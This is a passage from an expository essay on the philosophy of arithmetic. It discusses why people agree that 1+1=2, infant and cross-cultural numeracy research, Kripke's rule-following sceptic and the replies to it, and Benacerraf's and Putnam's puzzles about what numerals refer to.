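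Critics thought this was far too grand. One replied that people share theorems because they start from the same axioms and apply the same rules, and that no "magical spirit realm" is necessary. Another pointed out that these people have very similar brains and a similar education.

The appeal to brains explains only part of the agreement, because desk calculators give the same answers too. The defender of convergence challenged the critics to describe a machine that gives 5 for 2+2 but that a reasonable person would still accept as doing arithmetic. One critic admitted that no such machine exists, but attributed this to our habits. When a calculator displays 5 for 2+2, we call it faulty and repair it until it displays 4, so all the calculators we call working agree.

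The defender had a good answer, which was that we are much more likely to find a wiring fault in the calculators that give 5 than in the others. We can therefore check whether a machine is following the rules without looking at its answer. Similarly, we can check each line of the derivation of 1+1=2 against the rules before we know where it will end. If the only test for following the rules were getting 2, the agreement would be trivial.

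The other reply, that shared axioms and rules explain the shared theorems, is correct, but there is still a definite fact about what follows from the axioms, which is what the defender had in mind. Two people can both follow the instruction "write down a number you like" and end up with different numbers. People who share the rules for addition get the same result because those rules leave no such freedom. Whether the fact is Platonic is a further question, since the rules of chess are just as definite and few players think chess requires a Platonic realm.

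The defender also relied on the fact that anyone who applies the rules correctly to 2+2 will get 4, which is not quite the fact that 2+2=4. Deductivists think that mathematical statements are only claims of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains that the view is attractive partly because what follows from the axioms is objective and independent of us, and because the view doesn't seem to require any abstract objects. If "1+1=2" means only that the sum follows from the axioms, the ideal agents' agreement is a good guide to its truth. If it is about numbers, the axioms must also be true of numbers for the agents' agreement to show that it is true.

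Actual people make mistakes, but agreement between them is useful evidence. If two people each get one sum in a hundred wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will both get the same sum wrong only once in ten thousand sums, and will give the same wrong answer even less often. But agreement only protects against independent mistakes. Any number of people could have checked Frege's derivations and correctly agreed that every step followed the rules, without noticing a problem with the axioms.

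## Whether different minds share the meaning of number words

The ideal agents share their definitions of "1", "2" and "+" only because we assumed they do, but we have to find out whether actual minds share theirs. People use many notations, so they don't all read the marks the same way. But minds that have never met, or never learned any notation, might still share the idea that one thing and another make two.

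Psychologists have looked for this idea in infants who can't yet speak and in adults whose languages have very few number words. We can't test aliens, so claims about them rest on argument alone.

### Infants and hidden dolls

In Wynn's *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), infants of about five months watched a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage. A screen came up and hid the doll, and then the infants saw a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, it revealed either two dolls or only one, because the experimenter could secretly remove a doll through a trap door. Other infants saw a subtraction, in which a hand removed one of two hidden dolls.

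Each infant saw six of these events, with right and wrong totals alternating. A hidden observer, who didn't know which total was being shown, timed how long the infant looked. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so looking longer at the wrong total would suggest that they expected the right one.

| Experiment | Event | Infants | Look at right total | Look at wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
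| 1 | 1+1 | 16 | 12.80 s (two dolls) | 13.36 s (one doll) |
| 1 | 2−1 | 16 | 10.54 s (one doll) | 13.73 s (two dolls) |
| 2 | 1+1 | 6 | 9.45 s (two dolls) | 12.08 s (one doll) |
| 2 | 2−1 | 10 | 8.05 s (one doll) | 10.98 s (two dolls) |
| 3 | 1+1 | 16 | 9.96 s (two dolls) | 11.89 s (three dolls) |

The third experiment matters because infants might expect only that adding a doll changes the number of dolls. That expectation would not explain why they looked longer at three dolls than at two, since both numbers differ from the original single doll. Wynn concluded that infants can calculate the exact results of simple sums, and that humans have this ability innately.

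The evidence for 1+1 is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, the infants who saw an addition looked at the wrong total only about half a second longer than at the right one. Wynn's statistical test compared the addition and subtraction groups, and most of the difference came from the subtraction group. Wynn also excluded 36 infants across the three experiments, 19 of them for strongly preferring one of the displays before the test began, though including those 19 gave the same pattern. Even if five-month-olds can add, they could have learned to do so since birth.

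### What the infants might be doing instead

The wrong total is the number of dolls the infant saw at the start, one in the 1+1 event and two in the 2−1 event. So an infant who simply likes familiar displays would look longer at the wrong totals. The psychologists Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed that infants prefer familiar displays and also larger groups, and the second preference would explain the result with three dolls. Cohen and Marks found a similar looking pattern when nobody added or removed anything.

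Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, doubted that familiarity explains Wynn's results. Cohen and Marks had used four possible outcomes instead of two, which may have overloaded the infants. Familiarity also can't explain why somewhat older infants succeed with solid objects but fail with piles of sand that look the same once they are on the stage.

Carey took another explanation more seriously, in which infants open a separate mental "file" for each object and notice when a file and an object don't match. An infant who sees two dolls then has a record of each doll, but nothing in the infant's mind stands for the number two. In one experiment, infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two buckets and then chose a bucket. They chose two crackers over one and three over two, but didn't reliably choose four over two, or even four over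 one. If they were comparing totals, four against one should have been easier than three against two, because the numbers are further apart. The failures make sense if infants can keep only three files open.

Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, tested the file explanation by recording where infants looked. Suppose a hand takes away the left-hand toy, but two toys are there when the screen drops. An infant who notices that two is the wrong number should pay extra attention to both toys, while an infant who is tracking each toy should pay extra attention only to the left one, which is out of place. Of 17 infants who saw the subtraction, 15 looked longer at the left toy. After an addition, when both toys belonged there, only 10 of 17 did. This favours tracking, though not decisively, because an infant who had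 counted might also stare at the toy that shouldn't be there.

It is also uncertain how reliable the basic effect is. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined 12 studies of 550 infants in total and found that infants looked about a third of a standard deviation longer at wrong totals. The effect was clear with live puppet shows but not with computer displays. This is a little worrying because a puppeteer knows which outcome is coming and could give it away.

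Journals also tend to publish successes. Christodoulou and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. One correction left a smaller but real effect, and the other reduced it to about zero. They thought the truth was probably in between. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a reanalysis of the same articles, supports the second correction. It counts 11 successes in 14 main tests and estimates that only about two of the 11 would succeed again if repeated exactly.

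Neither analysis includes the replication by Bremner and colleagues, in which 31 of 34 infants looked longer at the wrong total. That result is hard to attribute to chance. So the effect probably exists, at least with live displays, but there is much less evidence that it reflects arithmetic.

### Adults with few number words

The Pirahã and the Mundurukú are peoples of the Brazilian Amazon. The Pirahã language has words that linguists once translated as "one", "two" and "many". The Mundurukú have words for numbers up to about five, but use those above two loosely, so that the word for five can also describe six or seven things.

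The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in 2004 on tests with a handful of Pirahã adults. In the simplest one, he laid out a row of objects and asked the participant to put down the same number. In another, he dropped nuts into a can, took them out one at a time, and asked each time whether any were left. People did almost perfectly with up to two or three objects and increasingly badly with more, but their answers still centred on the right number, with a typical error of roughly 15 per cent.

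Four years later, Michael Frank and colleagues repeated some of these tests and got a different result for the simplest one. Pirahã adults could match a visible row almost perfectly, presumably by pairing the objects off. They made mistakes when the experimenter hid the row or used the can, both of which required them to remember how many objects there were. Frank's team also found that some speakers applied the supposed word for "one" to as many as six things, so the language may have no exact number words. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then tested another village and again found errors with visible rows. They suggested that the people in Frank's study had already learned some invented number words.

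Pierre Pica and colleagues tested 55 Mundurukú speakers in 2004. To test approximate addition, the researchers showed participants two clouds of dots disappearing into a can, one after the other, and asked whether the total was larger or smaller than a third cloud. The Mundurukú were right more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as French speakers. But they had trouble with exact subtractions such as six minus four, even though the answer was never more than two, and did well only when the starting number was below about four.

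These results suggest that people without number words can handle rough quantities, and can pair off the items in two visible groups to check whether the groups are equal. Keeping track of exactly seven things once they are out of sight seems to require number words or a substitute, such as a tally, though some researchers still think people could have the concepts without the words. None of this is evidence that people disagree about 1+1=2, since everyone is accurate with numbers that small, and lacking a word for seven doesn't imply a different belief about seven.

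### Pantsar on proto-arithmetic

Pantsar thinks it is a mistake to call the untaught abilities arithmetic. One is subitizing, or seeing at a glance how many things there are, which stops working after three or four. Another is estimation, which works for larger groups but is imprecise. According to *Testing the role of symbols in preschool numeracy*, six-month-olds bored with pictures of 8 objects regain interest when shown 16 but not 12. If five rectangles join five others behind a screen, infants look longer when 5 appear than when 10 do. Estimation this imprecise couldn't distinguish 10 from 11.

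Pantsar calls these abilities "proto-arithmetical" and reserves "arithmetic" for the learned practice of counting and calculating. We can describe what the infants see as "1+1=2", but it doesn't follow that they are adding. Researchers have also adapted Wynn's method for other animals, even jumping spiders, but *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of such work, notes that success need not involve an abstract concept of number.

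The untaught abilities still affect adults who can calculate. When people only have to decide whether two numerals are the same, they take longer with 71 and 65 than with 79 and 65. They could answer from the shapes alone, but they seem to estimate the quantities as well, without being able to help it.

In Pantsar's account, cultures build arithmetic out of these abilities over many generations. The Chinese, the Maya and the Greeks developed it independently, and their counting, adding and multiplying agree. The alphabet, by contrast, seems to have only one origin. The agreement between independent cultures suggests that something besides convention guides the development of arithmetic. But the Pirahã share the abilities and have not developed arithmetic, so the abilities alone are not enough to produce it.

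Pantsar means this account to explain why arithmetic seems objective, and why science can use it, without assuming that numbers exist independently of us. Arithmetic seems objective because it rests on abilities that humans share as widely as any, which makes it "maximally intersubjective". It is useful in science because the same abilities help us perceive a world of separate objects, and scientists start from that world. Pantsar doesn't deny that there are mathematical objects, but thinks we can explain arithmetical knowledge without them. On this view, someone who believes that 2+2=5 is at fault even if there are no such objects, because the belief conflicts with what they see when they look at small groups.

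### More than human agreement?

Explaining why everyone agrees doesn't by itself give us a reason to think everyone is right. The moon looks larger near the horizon to nearly everybody, but we know it is no larger there because we can measure it without relying on how large it looks.

Similarly, we trust counting over our untaught abilities when we check sums. Estimation can't distinguish 8+5=13 from 8+5=14, so we count to find out which is true, and if the count disagrees with our estimate, we reject the estimate. The shared abilities may therefore explain how people arrived at arithmetic, but they can't be what makes most sums true. This is easy to miss with 1+1=2, because perception and counting give the same answer.

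The philosopher Helen De Cruz has argued, roughly, that these abilities would not have evolved unless they were tracking something real. Pantsar replies that they may have evolved just because animals do better when they see food and predators as separate things. This division into separate things may belong to the world, or our minds may impose it on everything we observe, and we may never be able to tell which. The idea that our minds impose it seems a bit strained in the case of predators, since an animal that reacts to two leopards as if there were one is in danger from the other. But that is a fact about leopards, and it leaves open whether numbers also exist.

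Pantsar also imagines a world whose inhabitants have no number concepts. He holds that the conditions for "1+1=2" to be true would not be met there, but adds that the sentence would not be false or lack a truth value. These claims are hard to reconcile. Such a world lacks anyone who could state or understand the proposition, but Tarski's rules don't require such a person.

### Teaching arithmetic by radio

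In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published *Lincos*, a language designed to be taught by radio to beings who share no language with us. The lessons begin with arithmetic. Each number appears as that many pulses, so a lesson might be two pulses, an unfamiliar signal, three pulses, another unfamiliar signal and five pulses. After many such examples with different numbers, the receiver is supposed to work out that the two signals mean "plus" and "equals". Later lessons introduce binary numerals and variables, and eventually time and human behaviour.

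Arithmetic is a good place to start because it can be taught without pointing, which is ambiguous. In McKenzie (2022), *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, a linguist points at a sitting dog and says "dog" to an alien. The alien might think the word refers to the dog's colour or to sitting, or that the linguist is offering the dog as a gift. Lincos doesn't require pointing because three pulses are already an example of three.

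The receiver still has to attend to the number of pulses rather than their duration. If all the pulses are equally long, their total duration is proportional to their number, so a receiver who took "+" to mean combining durations would find every lesson correct.

Aliens might also count different things. McKenzie discusses the sentence "Four thousand ships passed through the lock", which can be true even if only a thousand ships passed through, four times each, because English speakers can count either ships or passages. Aliens might not distinguish objects from events as we do, and might not find the sentence ambiguous. This could make conversation very difficult, but it wouldn't affect the sums, because adding passages works just like adding ships.

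### Minsky's small machines

In 1985, the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a reason to expect that aliens would know arithmetic before we taught them any. It came from an experiment with Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a short list of rules. Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, went through the few thousand simplest ones. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a row of symbols longer by one, again and again.

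This is counting, and it leads easily to addition, since adding three is counting on three times. Minsky concluded that any mind that explores simple processes will soon come across arithmetic, and that it won't find a slightly different version of arithmetic among them.

Minsky's choice of Turing machines may have partly determined his result. A Turing machine's tape consists of separate squares with separate symbols, so there was already something to count before any machine started. If he had explored the simplest ways of mixing fluids or combining waves, counting might not have appeared so early. The argument is stronger for minds that store and copy separate symbols. Perhaps all advanced minds do, but the experiment can't show that.

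Minsky's other argument doesn't depend on how minds search. Suppose we try to invent a number system just like ours but without 4. If 2+2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and we also have to decide what 5+5 is. Once we have fixed all such problems, we have only given the old numbers new names. So aliens who have anything close to our arithmetic probably have our arithmetic in some other notation, but the argument doesn't show that they have anything close to it.

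### Minds with nothing to count

The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish, alone in the depths of the Pacific. It feels movement, temperature and pressure but never meets separate objects, so it has nothing to count and might never come up with whole numbers.

OrphanWilde's internet forum post *What are you counting?* applies the objection even to beings who do meet separate objects. A hunter with two sheep has about twice as much meat as a hunter with one. But a herder with a ram and a ewe may soon have three sheep, so for the herder a pair can be worth more than twice as much as a single sheep. A full description of two sheep also has to include how they are related to each other, which no description of either sheep alone contains. An alien interested in such things might have a different basic operation in place of "+" and naively expect everyone else in the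 universe to have it too.

Several readers replied that this changes the subject. As with the volumes of water and alcohol, the values of the sheep need not add up, but the numbers of sheep do. OrphanWilde agreed that one and one make two, and claimed only that this may be of little use outside a limited domain. Another reader thought that even aliens who favoured a different operation would recognise that other species were more likely to share ordinary arithmetic, because it predicts the physical world so well.

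The objection does show that a mind could be intelligent without having our idea of addition. But 1+1=2 would still be true, just as facts about checkmate are still true even if some beings don't have chess.

The jellyfish might still have a use for "+". It could add one rise in pressure to another, and its arithmetic would then be that of the real numbers, which measure continuous quantities. Tarski's work on the real numbers implies that no formula built from +, ×, < and the usual logical signs, with variables standing for real numbers, is true of exactly the whole numbers. So the jellyfish could know every truth that this language can express, including 1+1=2, and still be unable to define "whole number" in it.

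## What makes "+" mean addition

Most people who have learned arithmetic would say that they mean addition by "+". Metasemantics is the study of what gives signs their meanings, including what makes "+" mean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to an anthropologist asking what about a community puts its table manners in force, rather than just listing the rules. The statement that "+" means addition is like an item on that list, and Field complained that Tarski had given only a list.

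The equations x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y) fit exactly one operation on the natural numbers, so defining "+" by them seems to settle what it means. But many people use "+" correctly without having seen these equations. The equations also contain other signs, such as "S" and "=", and an unwritten "for all x and y". If those had different meanings, the equations could fit a different operation.

### Plus and quus

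The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this worry into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings without fully endorsing it, so philosophers often credit it to an imaginary "Kripkenstein".

Suppose that Ann has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68+57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should have answered 5. Perhaps "+" in her mouth has always stood for a different operation, "quus":

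x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum that Ann has ever done fits both operations. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Ann must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets us assume that Ann's memory is perfect and that we know everything about her mind and behaviour. If we still can't find the fact, we can't blame a lack of evidence. The problem also applies to the present, because if nothing made it true yesterday that Ann meant plus, nothing makes it true today.

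Kripke distinguished two senses in which the answer 125 can be right. It is right in the arithmetical sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The sceptic questions only whether it is also right in what Kripke called the metalinguistic sense, which requires that it fit what Ann meant by "68", "57" and "+".

Ann will probably protest that she was following a rule, not just producing answers. To add 68 and 57, she can count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more members. In that case the answer is 5. Ann has never joined a heap that large to another, so her past counting was also quounting.

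The formal definition can fail in the same way. If Ann used "all" to cover only numbers below 56, quus would satisfy both of her equations. If she uses "all" in its usual sense, quus does not satisfy the second, because 56 quus 57 is 5, while the successor of 56 quus 56 is 113.

Ann can explain a sign in words only by using other signs. Carroll's Tortoise exploited a similar regress, in which no list of accepted sentences could produce an inference. Looking in Ann's mind for something that isn't a sentence, such as a picture of merging heaps or a special feeling of adding, doesn't help either, because someone who was quadding could have the same picture and feeling.

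### Doubting 1+1

The quus example does not cast doubt on 1+1=2, because 1 quus 1 is also 2. Everybody has done this sum many times, so the sceptic's argument may seem not to apply to it.

Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, shows that the puzzle also applies to sums already done, though many philosophers present it as one about new cases. The sceptic can use an operation that changes with time, such as one Guardo calls "grus". In the past, x grus y was the same as x plus y, but now it is always 5. If Ann meant grus all along, then 2 was the right answer to "1+1" every time she gave it, but it will be wrong next time. The deviation could also depend on place, so that "+" means addition everywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower.

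Kripke made the general point himself, in a footnote that Guardo has found mentioned in only five other works. Even if Ann had once gone through the whole infinite addition table and given herself an explicit instruction for each entry, the sceptic could still say that she was now misinterpreting those instructions.

Grus is stranger than quus because its result depends on the date as well as on two numbers. One could object that this stops it from being an arithmetical operation, since addition takes only the two numbers. But many expressions, like "the president", refer to different things at different times while keeping the same rule of use, and the sceptic can ask what makes Ann's "+" different from them.

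So the sceptic can question even a familiar sum of small numbers. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about a single sum the next time somebody asks for it, so the basic problem isn't how a finite mind can store infinitely many answers.

### What Ann would say

Ann's record contains only the sums she has done, but there are also facts about how she would have answered sums she has not done. Perhaps to mean addition by "+" is simply to be disposed to answer with the sum. Ann was disposed to answer 125 to 68+57 before anyone asked her, which rules out quus as we first defined it.

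Dispositions include bad habits, though. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19+19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But on the simple dispositional view, Smith means a different operation, one without carrying, so 28 is correct.

Ann's dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ann might need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that she has the potential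 to do so with her own.

Jared Warren's "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020) is the most discussed recent attempt to solve both problems. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains it clearly. We do long addition in short steps, adding two digits, writing one down and perhaps carrying. Ann is disposed to perform each step even of an addition she could never finish, and Warren counts these linked dispositions together as a "composite" disposition to give the sum.

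To deal with errors, Warren counts only the answers that Ann would give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, those in which nothing interferes with her thinking. The answers must also be stable, meaning that the share of different answers shrinks towards zero as she keeps rechecking. So Ann can mean addition even if she makes mistakes when drunk or exhausted.

Guardo raises a problem for this account that arises even for 1+1, where the account looks most promising because the sum is short and hardly anyone gets it wrong. If Ann is disposed to answer 3 to "1+1" when very drunk, that is as much a fact about her as her disposition to answer 2 when sober. Why do only the sober answers determine what she means? We can't say it is because they are correct, since the dispositions were supposed to explain what makes an answer correct. Warren can say that normal conditions are those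 in which our mental capacities developed, but that doesn't explain why answers given in those conditions set the standard for the rest.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that Warren's conditions also allow deviant meanings. If we number Ann's attempts at a sum 1, 2, 3 and so on, one such meaning is a rule that requires quadding on the prime-numbered attempts and adding on the others. For 1+1 we need a slightly different rule, which requires the answer 5 on the prime-numbered attempts. Ann always answers 2, so she breaks this rule on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes become rarer, falling from 25 in the first hundred numbers to an average of fewer than 8 per hundred in the first million. The proportion of Ann's answers that break the rule therefore approaches zero, which is all that Warren's stability condition requires.

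Warren could reply that we should choose the rule that best fits a person's answers, and that Ann's answers fit addition perfectly but the other rule only nearly. This would work for Ann, but the rule that best fits Smith's answers is the operation without carrying, so we would again be treating a mistake as a correct answer.

Warren admits that a few errors may happen even in normal situations. Berg asks what would make them errors if the speaker's dispositions in normal situations determine the meaning. Someone might call both elms and beeches "elms", in good light and with a clear head, while believing that the word names only one kind of tree. We would say this person often misapplies the word, not that they mean "elm or beech" by it.

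Guardo also considers an operation that matches addition until next Tuesday and then switches. Guardo argues that Ann's dispositions can't exclude this switch, because she is disposed to answer 2 to "1+1" but not to "1+1 next Tuesday". If her dispositions did refer to Tuesday, the sceptic could ask what makes them about Tuesday. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a disposition can cover next Tuesday without representing the date. The salt in a jar, for example, is disposed to dissolve if it falls into water next Tuesday.

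The dispositional answer generally gives the right verdict about 1+1. It is hard to imagine that someone who consistently answers 3 while sober and attentive still means addition by "+". But the dispositional answer has trouble explaining why that verdict is right.

### Agreement with other people

Smith's mistake is easy to see because other people carry when they add. Kripke's own proposal on Wittgenstein's behalf, the "sceptical solution", relies on such comparisons. On this view, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for, but people can still be entitled to say that someone means addition. They may say it of Ann if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her wrong answers look like ordinary miscalculations. They could not say it of a child who kept answering 5 to 1+1. The practice is useful because customers who want five apples need a grocer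 who keeps counting the way they do.

Kripke warned against reading this proposal as a definition that makes the right answer whatever the community would give. If a whole community forgot to carry a digit in some enormous sum, that definition would count their answer as right. Wright (1984) adds that a community is no better off than a lone speaker if we are looking for objective meaning. Its members have also done only finitely many sums, and their shared record for 1+1 fits grus as well as Ann's does.

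Kripke's more careful version relies on a rule about when to say "Ann means addition", but the community's past use of that sentence fits more than one rule. For example, the rule might let people say it of adders until the end of this year and of quadders afterwards. If no fact determines which rule people follow in using "+", it is hard to see how any fact could determine which rule they follow in using this sentence. Boghossian and others conclude that the sceptical solution depends on the facts it gives up.

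According to Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, Kripke rejected the solution. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* goes further than Kripke and accepts that no standards of correctness govern our use of words. On this view, communication needs only agreement in people's dispositions, which would be enough for buying apples. But someone who answered 3 to 1+1 would then disagree with the rest of us without being wrong about anything they meant.

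### Lewis on natural meanings

David Lewis thought the naive reply to the sceptic was correct. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. Ann has no intention of treating large numbers differently, so she means addition.

The sceptic will ask what "the same way" means, since a quadder could claim to be doing that too. In 1983, Lewis answered that some similarities are real and don't depend on how we describe things. This is the distinction between natural and unnatural properties that Dasgupta discusses. Lewis admitted that addition isn't perfectly natural in the way electric charge is, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has to include "or else 5". When Ann's use of "+" fits several operations, she means the most natural of them. This also rules out grus, because its definition has an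 extra clause about time.

Lewis's proposal has the advantage of not relying on Ann's behaviour alone to determine what she means by "+". But Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. We have a reason to call charge natural, because physicists need it to state the laws of nature, but we may not have the same reason to call addition natural.

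Counting the clauses in a definition can't replace that reason, because the count depends on which operations are taken as basic. Let "quinus" be the operation that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57, and their sum otherwise. Someone who started with quus and quinus would have to define plus as "quus when both numbers are below 57, and quinus otherwise", so for them plus would have the more complicated definition. Lewis has to say that quus and quinus are the wrong operations to start with, whatever language someone speaks.

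Critics also complain that Ann simply knows what she means, and doesn't work it out by comparing how natural various operations are. This is less worrying, because naturalness could help make her mean addition even if she has never heard of naturalness, just as people can recognise water without knowing any chemistry.

### Meaning as a basic fact

All these answers, apart from the sceptical solution, try to explain the fact that Ann means addition in terms of other facts. But meaning addition could be a basic kind of mental state, which we can describe only with words like "mean" and "understand".

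Kripke called this move desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. He also doubted that a finite state in a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn and Boghossian replied that he had given no argument against irreducible facts about meaning. The sceptic shows at most that meaning isn't identical with behaviour, dispositions or feelings, and people who take meaning to be basic already agree with that.

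John McDowell thinks the mistake is the earlier assumption that whatever is in Ann's mind needs an interpretation before it can fit one answer and not another. Signs on paper need interpreting, but if understanding did too, each interpretation would need another, without end.

That stops the regress but leaves open how the basic state guides Ann to the answer 2. If she infers from her rule what to say in this case, she needs a rule for making the inference, and Boghossian argues that this starts a new regress. Alexander Miller answers that people with the right training apply a rule without any step in between. This plausibly describes what happens when somebody asks us for 1+1, but it is less satisfying as an explanation, because Miller describes the training as training in following rules, which is what we wanted to understand.

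Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, has a theory about why no answer satisfies everyone. When Ann thinks about her own case, it seems obvious that her grasp of "+" guides her. When we look at other people, it seems obvious that they can go wrong, by a standard independent of how things seem to them. An answer has to respect both points, but philosophers disagree about whether to begin from Ann's standpoint or an observer's. This fits the dispute fairly well, since an observer could record dispositions and community agreement, while the appeal to a basic state draws much of its support from Ann's confidence that she knows what she means.

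### Meaning and the sum

The sceptic needs addition to state the challenge. Quus is defined as giving x+y for small numbers, and grus is defined as having agreed with plus in the past. Both definitions presuppose that addition exists, and the story about Ann presupposes that it gives 125 for 68 and 57. As Guardo points out, the argument concludes that "+" doesn't refer to addition, not that addition doesn't exist.

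If Ann did mean grus, then her sentence "1+1=2" would have been true before the switch and would be false after it. One and one would still make two, but her sentence would no longer express that.

The sceptic denies only that anything about Ann fixes an interpretation. Objective semantics is therefore unaffected, because it concerns what is true once an interpretation is fixed. The argument about ideal rational agents is more vulnerable. Its first premise was that the agents share their definitions, and if the sceptic is right, nothing could make that premise true.

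The sceptic's argument applies to thoughts as well as words, so if it succeeded, nobody could say or even think that one and one make two. Nobody could state the argument either, which is a good reason to believe it goes wrong somewhere, even if philosophers haven't agreed on where.

If arithmetic is a set of norms that people adopt, as Wittgenstein sometimes seems to think, then the sceptic casts doubt on the truth of 1+1=2 as well as on the meaning of "+". On this view our rules make 1+1=2 true, and the sceptic argues that nothing determines which rules we follow.

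## What numerals refer to, and when it matters

Suppose the sceptic about "+" is wrong and Ann does mean addition. We can still ask what she refers to by "1" and "2". The description of the standard model pairs "2" with the number two, but it doesn't specify which object that is. There are several arguments that nothing does. That would not by itself keep "1+1=2" from having a definite truth value, because a sentence can have one even when nothing settles what its words refer to.

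### Ernie and Johnny

Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagined two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose parents taught them set theory before arithmetic. To introduce the numbers, the parents only had to tell the boys which familiar sets people call "1", "2" and "3".

Both boys learned that 1 is {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set. But they learned different rules for getting from one number to the next:

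- For Ernie, the successor of x is the set containing x and all the members of x. So 2 is {∅,{∅}}.
- For Johnny, the successor of x is the set containing only x. So 2 is {{∅}}.

Both boys can prove the usual laws of arithmetic for their sets. Both can also count, because a set has n members exactly when we can pair its members with the numbers from 1 to n. So they agree about every sum and about how many sheep are in a field. But they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie says it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones, while Johnny says it isn't, because the only member of his 17 is 16. When they ask other people who is right, they get no answer.

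If 3 is a set, it must be some particular set, so at least one of the boys is wrong. Benacerraf argued that there would then have to be a reason to prefer one definition to the other. But there is none, because the definitions differ only on points that have nothing to do with how we use number words. He concluded that numbers are not sets.

Mathematicians usually prefer Ernie's definition, partly because it gives the number n exactly n members. But a definition's convenience isn't evidence about what people referred to before anyone proposed it. Frege and Russell's definition, which makes 3 the class of all three-membered classes, may look less arbitrary, but Benacerraf objected that no consistent theory with the standard apparatus of sets contains such a class.

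### Swapping two and seven

One could accept Benacerraf's conclusion and say that "2" refers to the number two, which is an object but not a set. A second argument challenges this answer too, because that argument applies to objects of any kind.

If we changed the standard model only by making "2" denote seven and "7" denote two, "1+1=2" would be false. But we can also change "+" to match. To add in the new sense, we replace any two with seven and any seven with two, add in the ordinary way, and make the same replacement in the result. The new sum of one and one is seven, because their ordinary sum is two and we replace two with seven. Since "2" now denotes seven, "1+1=2" is still true. "1+1=3" is still false, because seven isn't three.

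If we adjust the other symbols in the same way, every sentence in the language of arithmetic keeps its truth value. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this the "push-through construction". It works for any structure and any one-to-one replacement of its objects, such as replacing numbers with sets. Structures that match in this way are isomorphic, as Ernie's numbers and Johnny's are. No calculation could reveal such a reinterpretation, whereas quus gives a different answer from addition for 68+57.

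The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such permutations to ask what fixes the reference of any word. If there were exactly as many cats as cherries, we could reinterpret "cat" as referring to cherries and adjust the rest of the language to compensate. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams, 2005) gives the example that there might be no fact about whether "London" refers to London or Sydney.

For cats and cities, a natural reply is that the things themselves cause us to use their words: cats cause us to use the word "cat", and cherries don't. But numbers don't seem to cause anything, which already made it difficult to extend causal theories of reference to "0". Button and Walsh note that it is much less obvious why "27" refers to 27 and not to some other object. Some philosophers accept that number words have no determinate reference.

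Accepting this gives us little reason to doubt that "1+1=2" is true. Nobody has settled exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Everest is higher than Ben Nevis wherever we reasonably draw the boundary. Similarly, "1+1=2" is true whichever of the isomorphic structures we choose. However, it becomes harder to say which proposition the sentence expresses, since there may be many equally good candidates.

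Mathematicians rarely worry about what numerals refer to. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, counts isomorphic models as the same interpretation and calls the search for what mathematical objects really are "a wild goose chase". That seems sensible, but it assumes that we have settled on one structure, and the usual axioms don't determine one.

### Non-standard models

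A non-standard model contains extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. For Robinson's weak theory Q, we can describe one completely enough to do sums in it. Take the natural numbers and add two further elements, a and b, each of which is its own successor. The new elements add like this:

- a+n=a and b+n=b, for every natural number n.
- x+a=b and x+b=a, for every element x, old or new.

With a suitable multiplication, all the axioms of Q hold. But a+b is a, while b+a is b, so the law x+y=y+x fails, and nobody can derive it in Q. Ordinary numbers still add as usual, so 1+1=2.

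Peano arithmetic excludes a and b, because we can prove by induction that no number is its own successor. But logicians use the compactness theorem to show that it doesn't exclude all extra elements. According to this theorem, a list of first-order sentences has a model if every finite selection from the list has one. If the list had no model, a contradiction would follow from it. The derivation of that contradiction would be finite, so it would use only finitely many sentences from the list, and those sentences would have no model either.

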